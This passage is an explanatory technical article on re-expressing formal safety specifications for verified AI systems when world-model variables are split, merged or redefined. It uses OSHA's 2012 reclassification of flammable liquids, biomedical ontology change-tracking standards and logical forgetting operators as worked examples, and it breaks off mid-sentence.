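# Re-expressing a formal safety specification after world-model variables are split, merged or redefined

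## What breaks when a world model's variables change

A formal safety specification states which outcomes an automated system may bring about, precisely enough for a computer to check. Its terms come from a world model, which is a mathematical description of the possible states of the system's surroundings and of how actions change them. A specification for a laboratory robot, for example, might refer to liquids, burners and distances as the model defines them. The model can change because engineers add detail or regulators redraw categories, and a learning system may reorganise its own variables as data comes in. The specification may then use terms that no longer exist or that now cover different things. Database administrators, logicians, software modellers and medical coders have long had to rewrite statements after such changes. The problem is newer for AI systems with formal guarantees,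 and the best-known general account of such systems does not resolve it.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and its fixed set of states

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety as well as a record of passing tests. One of these approaches is a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The guarantee has three components. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces evidence that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally in the form of a certificate (a proof object that a small program can check). In the paper's overview, the specification is "expressed in terms of the world model", so it has no separate vocabulary.

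The paper's appendix makes this exact. Fix a set $S$ of world states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $O$ of observations. A policy takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set, where a simpler model would return a single distribution, so that it can also represent ignorance to which nobody can attach a probability. Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies and $M$ for the set of all such world models. The specification is a function

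$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$$

that gives a score to each pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the answer lies in some permissible set.

Because $\psi$ takes the model as an argument, it still applies after some changes of model. Suppose the robot's engineers learn that solvent vapour spreads faster than they had thought, and they replace $m$ with a corrected model $m'$. Both models belong to $M$, so $\psi$ already has a value for $m'$, and the engineers only need to run the verifier again. If they change the variables instead, a new set of states $S'$ replaces $S$, and the new model does not belong to $M$, so the old $\psi$ has no value for it. The old certificate is still a valid proof, but only about the model they replaced.

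Dalrymple and colleagues give no procedure for re-expressing a specification when a world model's variables change, but parts of their paper are relevant. They require a world model detailed enough to express the specifications of interest, and they note that more abstract states can make a specification easier to state and verify, with some loss of accuracy. They also define a "sound abstraction" between a detailed model and a coarser one. A relation maps each detailed state to a set of abstract states, and the coarse model must allow everything the detailed model can do, as translated by that relation. A change of variables needs a similar link between two sets of states, but the paper uses this one to connect a world model to the laws of physics. The definition constrains the dynamics, and the paper gives no way to translate the specification $\psi$ from one set of states to the other.

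The paper also recommends monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and handing over to a trustworthy backup controller if they appear. This catches wrong predictions, but it can miss a change in what the specification's terms mean. A model with redrawn categories may predict exactly as well as before. It may still predict that the same solvents evaporate at the same rate and catch fire at the same temperature. The monitor would then detect no problem, even if "flammable" in the specification had come to cover a different set of liquids.

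The omission matters more for this research programme than it would for, say, verifying a fixed aircraft controller. Several of the modelling methods in the paper build the model gradually, for instance by revising a program as new data arrives or by refining a coarse three-dimensional scene, and such methods will probably change the variables sometimes. According to the paper, costs should also fall over time because developers could check each new AI system against existing specifications. That saving depends on the new system's world model sharing a vocabulary with the old one, or on developers having a reliable way to translate the specifications.

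### A "never" rule and its terms

Take a laboratory robot that fetches and carries containers of liquid and must never bring a flammable one near a source of ignition. In a standard notation for statements about time, the rule is

$$\Box\,\forall x\;\neg\big(\mathit{Flammable}(x) \wedge \mathit{NearIgnition}(x)\big)$$

The box means "at every moment", and $x$ ranges over the liquids the robot is handling, so the formula means that no such liquid is ever both flammable and near a source of ignition. A natural choice of $\psi$ would be the lowest probability, among the distributions the world model allows, that this formula stays true throughout the robot's shift.

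A state is a complete assignment of values to the model's variables at one moment. For example, container 7 holds turpentine and stands on bench 2, where the burner is lit. $\mathit{Flammable}(x)$ and $\mathit{NearIgnition}(x)$ are atomic predicates, the smallest true-or-false statements in the specification. The vocabulary, which logicians call a signature, is all the variables, categories and relations that a model or specification may mention. The extension of a predicate is the set of things or states of which it is true.

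The result of checking a formula depends only on each predicate's extension, meaning the set of things it applies to in each state. If the same liquids count as flammable and as near ignition in every state of two models, the formula gets the same result in both, whatever the predicates are called. The results can differ for the same situation when a predicate has the same name in both models but applies to different liquids.

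A vocabulary can change in three basic ways, which real revisions usually combine. A split turns one term into several, a merge turns several terms into one, and a redefinition keeps a term's name but changes what it applies to.

### Flammable liquids before and after 2012

The word "flammable" in American workplaces went through such a mixture of changes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, governs the storage and handling of flammable liquids under rule 29 CFR 1910.106, which sorts them mainly by flashpoint. The current text, OSHA's *Flammable liquids*, defines flashpoint as the lowest temperature at which a liquid in a test vessel gives off enough vapour to form an ignitable mixture with the air near its surface. OSHA (2006) used the same definition, although the categories based on flashpoint have since changed.

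Under OSHA's old rule, a liquid was flammable if its flashpoint was below 100°F (37.8°C) and combustible if its flashpoint was at or above that. *Hazard Communication* (2012) aligned OSHA's standards with the United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals. It dropped the category "combustible liquid" and extended "flammable liquid" to cover flashpoints up to 93°C, in four numbered categories.

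| Old class | Flashpoint | Boiling point | New category | Flashpoint | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable, Class IA | below 73°F (22.8°C) | below 100°F (37.8°C) | Flammable, Category 1 | below 73.4°F (23°C) | at or below 95°F (35°C) |
| Flammable, Class IB | below 73°F (22.8°C) | at or above 100°F (37.8°C) | Flammable, Category 2 | below 73.4°F (23°C) | above 95°F (35°C) |
| Flammable, Class IC | from 73°F (22.8°C) to below 100°F (37.8°C) | any | Flammable, Category 3 | from 73.4°F (23°C) to 140°F (60°C) inclusive | any |
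| Combustible, Class II | from 100°F (37.8°C) to below 140°F (60°C) | any | Flammable, Category 3 | as in the row above | any |
| Combustible, Class IIIA | from 140°F (60°C) to below 200°F (93.3°C) | any | Flammable, Category 4 | above 140°F (60°C), up to and including 199.4°F (93°C) | any |
| Combustible, Class IIIB | 200°F (93.3°C) or above | any | none | above 199.4°F (93°C) | any |

The old figures come from the comparison OSHA printed with the 2012 rule, and the new ones match the current text. The rows line up only approximately. A liquid with a flashpoint of exactly 140°F moved from Class IIIA to Category 3, and one with a flashpoint of 199.7°F is no longer in any numbered category. OSHA treated these shifts as rounding.

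A comparison table can also leave out parts of a definition. NOAA's *Flammable and Combustible Liquids*, an older copy of the rule on a training site, exempts from Class II any mixture in which components with flashpoints of 200°F or higher make up at least 99 percent of the volume. OSHA's comparison table omits this exemption, and the current definition of Category 3 has no equivalent. Someone who rewrote a specification from the table alone would not know the exemption had existed.

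"Flammable liquid" kept its name but was redefined, with the top of its range rising from just under 37.8°C to 93°C. Category 3 merges Class IC, whose members were flammable under the old rule, with Class II, whose members were combustible. "Combustible liquid" was split, and its members went to Category 3, Category 4, or no category.

Class IA split as well, because the boiling-point cutoff for the most volatile liquids fell from 100°F to 95°F. Liquids that boil between those temperatures went to Category 2, and the rest went to Category 1. OSHA checked about 900 substances in a standard chemistry handbook, 754 of them liquids. It found that only about 1 percent of the flammable liquids would move to Category 2 because of the new cutoff, but these made up roughly 15 percent of the liquids in Class IA.

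### Three ways for the old rule to fail

If a robot gets a world model with new categories but keeps its old specification, what goes wrong depends on how the engineers wrote that specification.

Suppose they had spelled out "flammable" as Class IA, Class IB or Class IC. The new model has no such classes, so a strict verifier stops with an error. This is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the robot has no certificate until somebody repairs the specification. Looser software may treat an unknown class as an empty one. Then $\mathit{Flammable}(x)$ is false of every liquid, so nothing can be both flammable and near a flame, and the "never" formula is true whatever the robot does. The verifier would certify a robot that carried ether past a lit burner. Something similar happened with a hospital alert that silently stopped firing.

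OSHA also had to deal with a missing term. Its rule on spray finishing applied to combustible liquids, including those with flashpoints above 93°C (199.4°F), for which the UN system has no category. Two trade associations asked the agency to end this rule's coverage at 199.4°F too, for consistency. The agency refused, saying that workers would lose an existing protection. Labels on Category 4 liquids still carry the word "combustible", so a robot that read labels would face a redefined term rather than a missing one. On labels, the word now applies only to liquids with flashpoints between 60°C and 93°C, whereas under the old rule it covered everything from 37.8°C up.

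Redefinition is harder to notice. If the engineers had written $\mathit{Flammable}(x)$ and relied on the model's definition, every symbol in the formula would still exist after the update. The verifier would run and return an answer, but it would be checking a different property. The formula would now ban the robot from carrying paint thinner with a flashpoint of 104°F past a hotplate, which it allowed before the update.

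Something very similar nearly happened with OSHA's process-safety rule, which applies to sites that hold 10,000 pounds or more of a flammable liquid or gas in one place. The rule took its definition of "flammable liquid" from the hazard communication standard, OSHA's general rule on chemical labels and data sheets, and OSHA was about to change that definition. If OSHA had left the process-safety rule's wording alone, the rule would have expanded from liquids with flashpoints below 100°F to liquids with flashpoints up to 199.4°F, and it would have covered many more industrial processes without anyone having decided that it should. OSHA caught this because it was checking its other standards for such side effects. Whoever maintains a robot's specification would have to do the same for every definition the specification borrows.

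Laboratories were exposed in the same way, because in the 2012 revision OSHA deleted the laboratory standard's own definitions of "flammable", "combustible liquid" and "flashpoint" so that the hazard communication standard's definitions would apply there too. According to the North Carolina Department of Labor, OSHA amended the hazard communication standard again in May 2024, chiefly to match a later revision of the UN system. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard; Corrections* later fixed errors, most of them from that amendment.

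Even before 2012, "flammable" had more than one meaning in practice. OSHA's construction standard drew the line between flammable and combustible at a flashpoint of 140°F, while its general-industry rule drew it at 100°F. The agency also checked a random selection of manufacturers' data sheets and found cyclohexanone, with a flashpoint of 111°F, described as flammable although the general rule classed it as combustible. The predicate's name was therefore poor evidence of its extension even when nobody was revising the definition. The problem may be worse for learned predicates. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications in which a neural network decides which physical states count as an instance of some human concept. Retraining that network could redefine the concept without changing the specification's text.

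In the paint-thinner case, the robot errs towards caution by refusing to carry liquids that it used to carry. This is luck, because the predicate appears in a prohibition and its extension happened to grow. If the extension had shrunk, the unchanged formula would have allowed the robot to carry dangerous liquids.

The remaining failure appears when someone tries to restore the old meaning using the new categories, because no combination of whole categories matches the old set of flammable liquids. In OSHA's sample of data sheets, turpentine has a flashpoint of 95°F, which made it flammable under the old rule, while the paint thinner, at 104°F, was combustible. Both are now in Category 3, which includes liquids on either side of the old 100°F boundary. A ban on Categories 1 and 2 therefore lets the robot carry turpentine to a flame, but extending the ban to Category 3 also stops it carrying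 the thinner.

People who commented on the 2012 rule predicted this problem. The National Fire Protection Association, whose codes American fire departments and engineers use, pointed out that workers could tell from the old classification whether a liquid could ignite at ordinary temperatures (flammable) or usually needed some heating first (combustible). The consultancy ORC Worldwide described two scenarios. In the first, an engineer designing a warehouse for Category 3 liquids treats them as the old combustibles and leaves out the electrical precautions that flammable liquids require, and the warehouse burns down. In the second, a dry cleaner without sprinklers swaps one Category 3 solvent for another after the manufacturer says the category is the same. The new solvent is flammable under the old definition, and the shop burns.

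OSHA was not persuaded. It replied that competent designers work from the measured flashpoint, not the category name, that building and fire codes would apply anyway, and that anyone misled by the word "flammable" should err on the side of safety. The last point seems weak against ORC's engineer, who was misled by the category number and erred on the unsafe side. The first point is much stronger, at least for people, who can look up the flashpoint on a data sheet.

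The old boundary between Classes IA and IB causes the same trouble on a smaller scale, since it now runs through Category 2. Pentane is one of the liquids affected. According to the ISHN trade-press article *OSHA fire code liquid classifications take different directions*, OSHA used to limit pentane to a two-gallon safety can and now allows five gallons. The amount an employer may keep outside a storage room or safety cabinet rose from 25 gallons to 120. Fire codes kept the old boiling-point cutoff. Most commenters told OSHA they thought the shift insignificant, and they may well have been right about the overall risk. For pentane, though, the new category gives less protection than the old class did, so a revised vocabulary does not always err towards caution.

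Whether a robot could go by the flashpoint, as OSHA advises, depends on what its new world model records. Let $h$ be the correspondence between the two models, here a function that sends each old state to its counterpart in the new one. The new model can express an old predicate exactly only if the predicate has the same truth value in any two old states that $h$ sends to the same new state. If the new model records flashpoints, a bottle of turpentine and a bottle of paint thinner give different states, and the new model can still express the old distinction. If it records only the category, the two bottles give the same state. The old rule treated them differently, so no formula in the new vocabulary can reproduce it, and whoever rewrites the specification has to choose between forbidding too much and forbidding too little.

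## How medical and biological vocabularies record changes

Before engineers can rewrite a specification, they need to know which terms changed and which formulas mention them. Biologists and doctors have compiled lists of changed terms for more than twenty years, because their vocabularies change often and large databases depend on them.

The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what genes and their products do. Like any ontology, it also states relations among its terms, such as one process being part of another. It grew from 16,139 terms in February 2004 to 40,810 in January 2015, according to *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018). Curators annotate genes with these terms, and each annotation depends on what its term means, much as a formula in a safety specification depends on its predicates.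 When a term changes, someone has to find the annotations that use it and decide what to do with them.

### From raw differences to splits and merges

The simplest way to compare two releases is to list the terms and relations that appear in only one of them. Such a list is accurate but hard to use. If editors merge two terms into a third, the list shows two deletions, and a curator who relies on it may discard annotations that only needed a new label.

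*PROMPTDIFF* (Noy and Musen, 2002) describes an early program for finding the real changes between ontology versions. The program combines ten rules of thumb for pairing old terms with new ones, and feeds the results of each into the others until no more changes appear. It correctly identified 96 percent of the matches between ontology versions from large projects.

*COnto–Diff* (Hartung, Groß and Rahm, 2013) identifies changes between versions of an ontology in two stages. It first matches old terms to new ones, then applies fixed rules to classify the change each match represents. The paper's running example is a small part of an anatomy ontology in which editors merged two redundant terms, "accessory cochlear nucleus" and "anterior cochlear nucleus", into "cochlear ventral nucleus". The matching stage can link all three because editors often keep an old name or identifier as a synonym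 of the new term.

A basic rule then looks for matched terms with different identifiers, neither of them obsolete, and records a "map" from the old one to the new one. This gives two maps with the same target. The next rule turns them into a merge. Together with a tidying rule that combines merges into the same target, it amounts to

$$\mathrm{map}(a,c)\wedge\mathrm{map}(b,c)\wedge a\neq b\wedge\neg\exists d\,\big(d\neq c\wedge(\mathrm{map}(a,d)\vee\mathrm{map}(b,d))\big)\Rightarrow\mathrm{merge}(\{a,b\},c)$$

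Two old terms have merged if both map to the same new term and neither maps to anything else. Conversely, an old term has split if it maps to two different new terms and no other old term maps to either of them. Other rules group newly added terms into whole branches. In the full example, the software reduced 26 basic changes to 10 more meaningful ones.

The conditions in the merge rule leave one case undecided. Suppose $a$ maps to both $b$ and $c$, while $d$ also maps to $b$. Then $a$ may have split into $b$ and $c$, or $a$ and $d$ may have merged into $b$. The matches don't show which happened, so the software leaves the basic maps as they are. OSHA's flammable liquid classes follow this pattern. Class IA went to Categories 1 and 2, and Class IB also went to Category 2. Given those matches, the rules would report neither a split nor a merge, and an engineer would have to read the definitions.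 If we ignore the rounding of temperatures, Classes IC and II both went entirely to Category 3, so the rules would report a merge.

Redefinition is a bigger gap, because COnto-Diff treats two terms as the same if they have the same identifier. If "flammable liquid" kept its identifier through the 2012 revision, the software would at best report that the text of the definition had changed, not whether the term now covered different liquids.

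Hartung and colleagues tested the software on yearly releases of four biomedical ontologies. The compact list of changes was between 30 and 43 percent as long as the basic one. For the Gene Ontology from January 2009 to January 2010, the compact list had 4,304 entries and the basic one had 13,570. They also applied each set of changes to the old release and then reversed them, and recovered every original term and relation. This confirms that the list of changes is complete, but it is weak evidence that the list is right about meaning, since changes based on a false match would also reverse correctly.

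Detecting merges depends heavily on how terms are matched. In a comparison on an ontology of mouse anatomy, COnto-Diff found four merges, all correct, while PROMPTdiff found none of them. PROMPTdiff reported two of the merged terms as deleted and matched the other two to unrelated terms. For example, it matched a redundant entry for "smooth muscle tissue" to a nucleus in the amygdala, a part of the brain. Hartung and colleagues had an advantage with COnto-Diff because their matcher used old identifiers that the editors had stored as synonyms. They would not have this advantage with a world model whose developers discard old identifiers.

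### What a retired term leaves behind

People who change a vocabulary usually know why, and they can record the reason at the time. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, has a detailed scheme for this. Editors make a term inactive rather than deleting it, give a reason, and usually add a "historical association" that points to one or more active terms. The table below combines the rules in SNOMED International's *Concept Inactivation* with the definitions in its *Historical Association Reference Sets*, leaving out a few rarer cases.

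| Reason for retiring the term | Association | Active terms it points to | What the association means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | SAME AS | exactly one | The two terms have the same meaning |
| Error in the term's full name | REPLACED BY | exactly one | Correcting the error may have changed the meaning |
| Ambiguous | POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO | one or more | Each target is one possible meaning |
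| Outdated, with one successor | REPLACED BY | one | The successor is similar or more general |
| Outdated, with several candidates | POSSIBLY REPLACED BY | two or more | For example, biologists have reclassified one organism as several |
| Compound term taken from a classification | PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO | two or more | A health record needs all the targets together |
| Meaning unknown | none | none | Nobody can tell what the term meant |

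The scheme separates certain replacements from possible ones, but only SAME AS marks the meaning as unchanged. Other certain replacements may cover different cases from the old term. In one of SNOMED International's examples of REPLACED BY, "Special care of patient with contagious disease" is replaced by "Care of patient with infectious disease", which sounds broader. In another, "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome" is replaced by "Normal variation in position", so an automatic substitution would turn a rule about patients with the syndrome into a rule about people with a normal variation.

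PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO raises a different problem for writing formulas. According to the editorial guide, it applies where the old term was intended to mean "A or B", but clinicians must record all of the targets, which suggests "A and B". A doctor can probably tell which is meant from the patient's notes. In a "never" rule the difference is large, because a ban on "A or B" covers everything that is either, while a ban on "A and B" covers only what is both.

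Choosing one of several possible meanings can also add information that nobody had. SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO* discusses an inactive anthrax code whose old entries might move to "inhalational anthrax". The patients' records would then show infection through the lungs, although none of the old code's synonyms specified this.

Uncertainty must also carry over from one release to the next. Under the rules in SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY*, if A is replaced by B, and B later turns out to be possibly equivalent to C or D, then A is only possibly equivalent to C or D. A specification that skipped several versions of its world model would need to combine the change records in the same way.

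The Gene Ontology belongs to the OBO Foundry, a group of biological ontologies with common rules. OBO Foundry's *Stability of Term Meaning* requires editors to create a new term, with a new identifier, if a revised definition would substantially change what the term refers to. Discovering more examples does not count as such a change. If a study finds 2,000 more phosphoproteins, "phosphoprotein" still refers to the same kind of protein. If OSHA had followed this rule, it would have needed a new term for the wider category, and an old formula would have failed with an error instead of changing meaning without warning. Editors must still judge which changes are minor.

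When OBO editors retire a term, they put the word "obsolete" before its name and remove it from every logical statement elsewhere in the ontology. An automated check reports an error if any still refers to it. The editors also set the term's "owl:deprecated" annotation to true in OWL, the standard web language for ontologies. OWL also has annotations for whole ontologies, which editors can use to name the previous version and declare the new one compatible or incompatible with it. Those annotations do not identify the terms that changed, and reasoning software ignores them.

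The Gene Ontology marks an obsolete term's successors in two ways. According to Gene Ontology's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term*, editors use "term replaced by" if another term has taken the old one's place, and "consider" if some existing terms might suit. obophenotype's *Keep terms up-to-date* explains that software can safely move annotations to a "replaced by" term, while a person has to choose among the "consider" terms. The documentation of INCATools, a collection of open-source ontology software, gives "ribosomal chaperone activity" as an example of the "consider" case. Editors retired the term because it described a class of gene products and a biological process, when it should have described a molecular function. Its entry lists several other terms, none of which carries the old meaning by itself.

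Merging two terms usually affects other terms too. Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* explains that if editors merge X into Y, and "regulation of X" and "regulation of Y" also exist, they have to merge those two terms as well. They also have to check the name and definition of every term that refers to X. A predicate such as "near a flammable liquid" would need the same treatment after a change to "flammable".

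### Recording matches and edits in a standard form

These retirement records link terms within one vocabulary, but links between vocabularies are often much cruder. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) report in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* that, in their experience, most are simple tables, often with just two columns of matching terms. Such a table does not show whether two terms mean the same thing, who decided that they match, or whether a missing pair was rejected or never considered.

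SSSOM is a table format for recording matches between terms in different vocabularies. The 2022 version required four entries for each match: the two terms, the relation between them, and the method used to match them, such as a comparison of names or an expert's decision. The main relations are exact, broad and narrow. A broad match means the second term is broader than the first. Optional columns hold the author, reviewer, confidence, software and versions of both vocabularies. Curators can also record the matches they rejected.

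Matentzoglu and colleagues show how leaving out the relation can cause errors. A service called OxO lets users follow chains of cross-references between ontologies. From "free limb", one step leads to "limb", which is fine, but a second leads to "extremities", which usually means hands and feet. The cross-reference from "limb" to "extremities" was only a loose one, but OxO did not distinguish loose references from exact ones, so the error passed along the chain.

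For a change like OSHA's, SSSOM would record that Category 3 is broader than the old Class II, but it has no good entry for Class IA and Category 2, which overlap without either containing the other. For such pairs, the recommended relations include only "close" and "related", which are too imprecise to use in a proof. The 2022 format also paired single terms, so it could not express an exact translation such as "Category 1, Category 2, or Category 3 with a flashpoint below 100°F". Matentzoglu and colleagues left such expressions out of the basic format to keep it simple and were drafting an extension for them.

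SSSOM describes how terms relate, but not how an editor changed them. Groß, Pruski and Rahm (2016), in *Evolution of biomedical ontologies and mappings*, noted that no standard language existed for documenting changes. Hegde, Vendetti and colleagues (2024) offer one, KGCL, in *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*. Its commands look like English but have a strict grammar, such as "rename ENVO:01000575 from 'wax' to 'oil'". The same command can describe a past change or request a new one. A program called Ontobot reads commands that users post on an ontology's GitHub page and drafts the edit, which a curator must approve. The public ontology library BioPortal now uses KGCL behind its change-request forms, according to *BioPortal* (2025).

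In a survey by Hegde and colleagues, 82 percent of ontology users said staying informed about changes was very or extremely important. Only 17 percent were very or extremely satisfied with how quickly editors made the changes they requested.

KGCL handles simple edits better than the merges and splits that matter most here. Hegde and colleagues write that they have yet to consider concept merges and splits. The published schema does include a command for merging one term into another, described in INCATools' *NodeDirectMerge*, but it doesn't cover splits. The renaming command records that a label changed from "wax" to "oil", but a reader would have to compare the definitions to learn whether the term now covers different substances.

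INCATools' *NodeObsoletionWithDirectReplacement* makes a distinction that would transfer well to safety specifications. Software may automatically update every reference to a retired term if the replacement is "direct", but not if it is "nondirect". The editor who retires the term decides once which kind applies, and every program that uses the vocabulary can follow that decision.

### How much vocabulary changes affect results

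Hartung and colleagues measured how often such decisions need a person. They checked how changes to the Gene Ontology up to January 2011 affected a curated set of human gene annotations from May 2008. They counted 946 merges, retirements, and splits in which a term with no subterms gained some. About a third of these changes affected at least one annotation, and together they affected 1,029 annotations.

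Merges accounted for only 125 of the affected annotations. Hartung and colleagues would move these to the merged term automatically. The other 904 involved splits and retirements, for which they recommend asking an expert. Software could therefore find all of the affected annotations but update only about 12 percent of them without an expert. The share may be even lower for safety rules, because moving an annotation to a broader merged term makes it vaguer but keeps it true, while broadening a term in a "never" rule makes the rule forbid more.

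Mappings between two ontologies also go out of date when either ontology changes. DyKOSMap, a framework by Dos Reis and colleagues described in *Context-based refinement of mappings in evolving life science ontologies* (2023), adapts mappings according to the type of change and the conceptual information around each mapping. The type matters because a program might move the old mapping to the new terms after a split but removes it after a deletion, as Diaz Benavides, Cardoso and colleagues explain in *Analysis and implementation of the DynDiff tool when comparing versions of ontology* (2023). A tool that misclassifies a merge as a deletion, as PROMPTdiff did with the mouse anatomy, would therefore remove a mapping that it should have moved. If that mapping supported a prohibition, the prohibition could lose part of its coverage.

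Tomczak and colleagues studied how changes to a vocabulary affect conclusions that depend on it. Biologists often start with a list of genes that are unusually active or inactive in a disease, and look for "enriched" Gene Ontology terms, which are attached to more of those genes than chance would predict. The team derived gene lists from 104 disease analyses, covering 92 diseases and more than 23,000 human samples. They ran the same statistical test on each list with Gene Ontology releases from 2004 to 2015.

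They compared each set of enriched terms $A$ with the set $B$ from a reference version of March 2015, using the Jaccard index

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no term in common. They varied the ontology and the annotations separately. With the annotations fixed at January 2015, the median score was 0.27 for the 2004 ontology and rose to 1 for the 2015 one. With the ontology fixed and the annotations varied, the median stayed between 0.038 and 0.1 until 2010, and then climbed steadily.

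Influenza shows how this happened. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to the infection by producing interferon-gamma. The term "response to interferon-gamma" did not enter the Gene Ontology until March 2008, and up to 2011 curators had attached it to only 15 genes, two of which were among the 967 on the influenza list. By 2012 they had attached it to 87 genes, and from then on the test found it. With the earlier versions, the test ran normally, but its results left out a well-known part of the disease.

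These were new analyses of old data, so they do not show how many published conclusions were wrong. The Jaccard index is also strict, because it counts a term as lost even if a near-synonym has replaced it. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (2025) reports that an earlier study by Groß and colleagues found results surprisingly stable once similar terms counted as matches. That is probably the fairer measure for a biologist reading a list of terms, but a verifier needs the exact predicate that a formula mentions and cannot substitute a similar one.

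The separate results for annotations also matter for AI systems. Retraining a classifier or updating the database that assigns liquids to categories can change what a robot does even if every definition stays the same. Engineers therefore need to record the versions of the classifier and the database as well as the version of the vocabulary.

### The minimum record for a changed term

A safety specification needs more than any one of these systems provides. It can take the distinction between certain and possible replacements from SNOMED CT, the relation and its provenance from SSSOM, and the editor's decision about automatic updates from KGCL. It also needs an entry for overlapping terms and a place for an exact condition, if the new model can express one.

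Finally, it needs a list of everything that depends on the term. Software can compile this list by starting with the formulas and definitions that mention the term, adding whatever mentions those definitions, and repeating until it finds nothing new. That search would have found OSHA's process-safety rule, which uses a borrowed definition. The table shows a minimum record for "flammable liquid" after the 2012 revision.

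| Entry | Record for the old "flammable liquid" |
|---|---|
| Old definition and version | Flashpoint below 100°F, in OSHA's rule before 2012 |
| Kind of change | Redefinition: same name, higher upper limit |
| Relation to each new term | Categories 1 and 2 are narrower, Category 3 overlaps, Category 4 has no liquids in common, and the new "flammable liquid" is broader |
| Exact condition in the new model | Flashpoint below 100°F, if the model records flashpoints |
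| Automatic replacement allowed? | No |
| Evidence and reviewer | The full text of both rules, with the name of the person who compared them |
| Rejected matches | Categories 1 to 3 together, because they include paint thinner with a flashpoint of 104°F |
| What decides membership | The version of the data sheets or classifier that assigns liquids to categories |
| What depends on the term | The robot's "never" rule, any definition that borrows the term, and every certificate that relies on either |

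## Translating a predicate when a variable is split, merged or redrawn

Once engineers have recorded how the old and new terms relate, they can rewrite the formulas. They can translate every predicate exactly if each state of the new model determines a single state of the old one. Otherwise, they may have to choose between a version that is too broad and one that is too narrow, and the safe choice depends on where the predicate appears in the rule.

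### When each new state determines one old state

Suppose the old model of the laboratory recorded only that a container held "solvent", and the new model records whether the solvent is acetone, xylene or ethanol. Anyone who knows the new value can work out the old one. Write $a$ for the function that does this:

$$a : \mathrm{New} \to \mathrm{Old}$$

An old predicate $P$ then becomes a new predicate $P'$, defined for each new state $t$ by

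$$P'(t) = P(a(t))$$

Evaluating $P'$ means converting the new state back into its old form and applying the old predicate. For example, when the solvent variable is split by chemical, "no solvent in the sink" becomes "no acetone, xylene or ethanol in the sink".

This loses nothing, because $P'$ is true of exactly those new states whose old forms satisfied $P$. Engineers can translate the atomic predicates one at a time and leave every "and", "or", "not" and "always" unchanged, but they need to check what the formula's variables range over. If the new model treats a two-chambered bottle as two containers, "for every container" covers different things from before, and $a$ has to match the chambers to the bottle.

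The translation preserves exactly what the old rule required, which may no longer be what anyone wants. Engineers often split a category because its members are dangerous in different ways. If the old rule let the robot carry any solvent within a metre of a heater, the translated rule will still allow this for the most volatile one. The engineers may well want to tighten the rule, but should do so in a separate change so that reviewers can tell a translation from a new policy.

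### When one new state covers several old ones

A merge works the other way. If the new model records only that a liquid is in Category 3, the liquid could have been flammable or combustible under the old rule, so there is no function $a$. Write $R(t)$ for the set of old states that correspond to the new state $t$. There are two natural translations:

$$P_{\text{some}}(t) = \exists s \in R(t)\; P(s) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{all}}(t) = \forall s \in R(t)\; P(s)$$

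The "some" translation is true if at least one corresponding old state satisfied $P$. It is an over-approximation, covering everything $P$ covered and perhaps more. The "all" translation is true only if every corresponding old state satisfied $P$. It is an under-approximation, covering only what $P$ covered and perhaps not all of it. For the old "flammable", the "some" translation is Categories 1 to 3 and the "all" translation is Categories 1 and 2. If the two translations agree on every state, they are exact.

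Both formulas go wrong if a new state has no old counterpart, as when the new model includes spray cans and the old one did not. $R(t)$ is then empty, so the "some" formula is false and the "all" formula is true. A spray can would count as free of every old hazard and as meeting every old condition for permission. Engineers therefore have to find such states and decide explicitly how to treat them. OSHA's rule does something like this by treating flammable aerosols as Category 1 flammable liquids for some storage purposes.

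Logicians know this problem as "forgetting" part of a vocabulary. Doherty and Szałas (2023), in *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions*, study it for statements built from true-or-false variables. To forget a variable $p$ in a formula $A$, one substitutes "false" and "true" for $p$ and combines the results:

$$\exists p\,A = A(p{=}\text{false}) \vee A(p{=}\text{true}) \qquad\qquad \forall p\,A = A(p{=}\text{false}) \wedge A(p{=}\text{true})$$

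The "or" version was already standard, and Doherty and Szałas added the "and" version. They prove that these are the best approximations in the reduced vocabulary. Any formula in that vocabulary that follows from $A$ also follows from $\exists p\,A$, and any that implies $A$ also implies $\forall p\,A$. An engineer who has computed both therefore need not look for a tighter bound unless more facts are available.

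Background knowledge sometimes makes an exact translation possible. Doherty and Szałas also discuss related formulas that take such knowledge into account. With a background theory $T$, the "some" version becomes $\exists p\,(T \wedge A)$, which ignores cases that $T$ rules out. If a laboratory stocks kerosene and diesel but nothing in Category 3 with a flashpoint below 100°F, then none of its Category 3 liquids are flammable under the old definition, and a ban on Categories 1 and 2 is exact. However, the robot's certificate then depends on the stock list, and it stops applying if the laboratory orders xylene, a Category 3 liquid with a flashpoint below 100°F.

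### Hazards, permissions and negation

A safe translation may forbid more than the old rule, but it must never allow anything the old rule forbade. A predicate that describes a hazard should therefore get the "some" translation, so that anything that might be hazardous counts as hazardous. A predicate that grants permission should get the "all" translation, so that the robot has permission only if every possibility would have qualified.

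An example from Doherty and Szałas shows what happens if engineers choose the wrong translation. A small expert system controls the pressure in a production process. It must keep the pressure low or medium at medium temperature, and low at high temperature. Then the temperature sensor breaks. The "some" translation is true at any pressure, so it imposes no limit. The "all" translation requires low pressure, which satisfies both rules at any temperature. Because the formula describes acceptable states, "all" is the safe choice here.

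Negation swaps the two versions:

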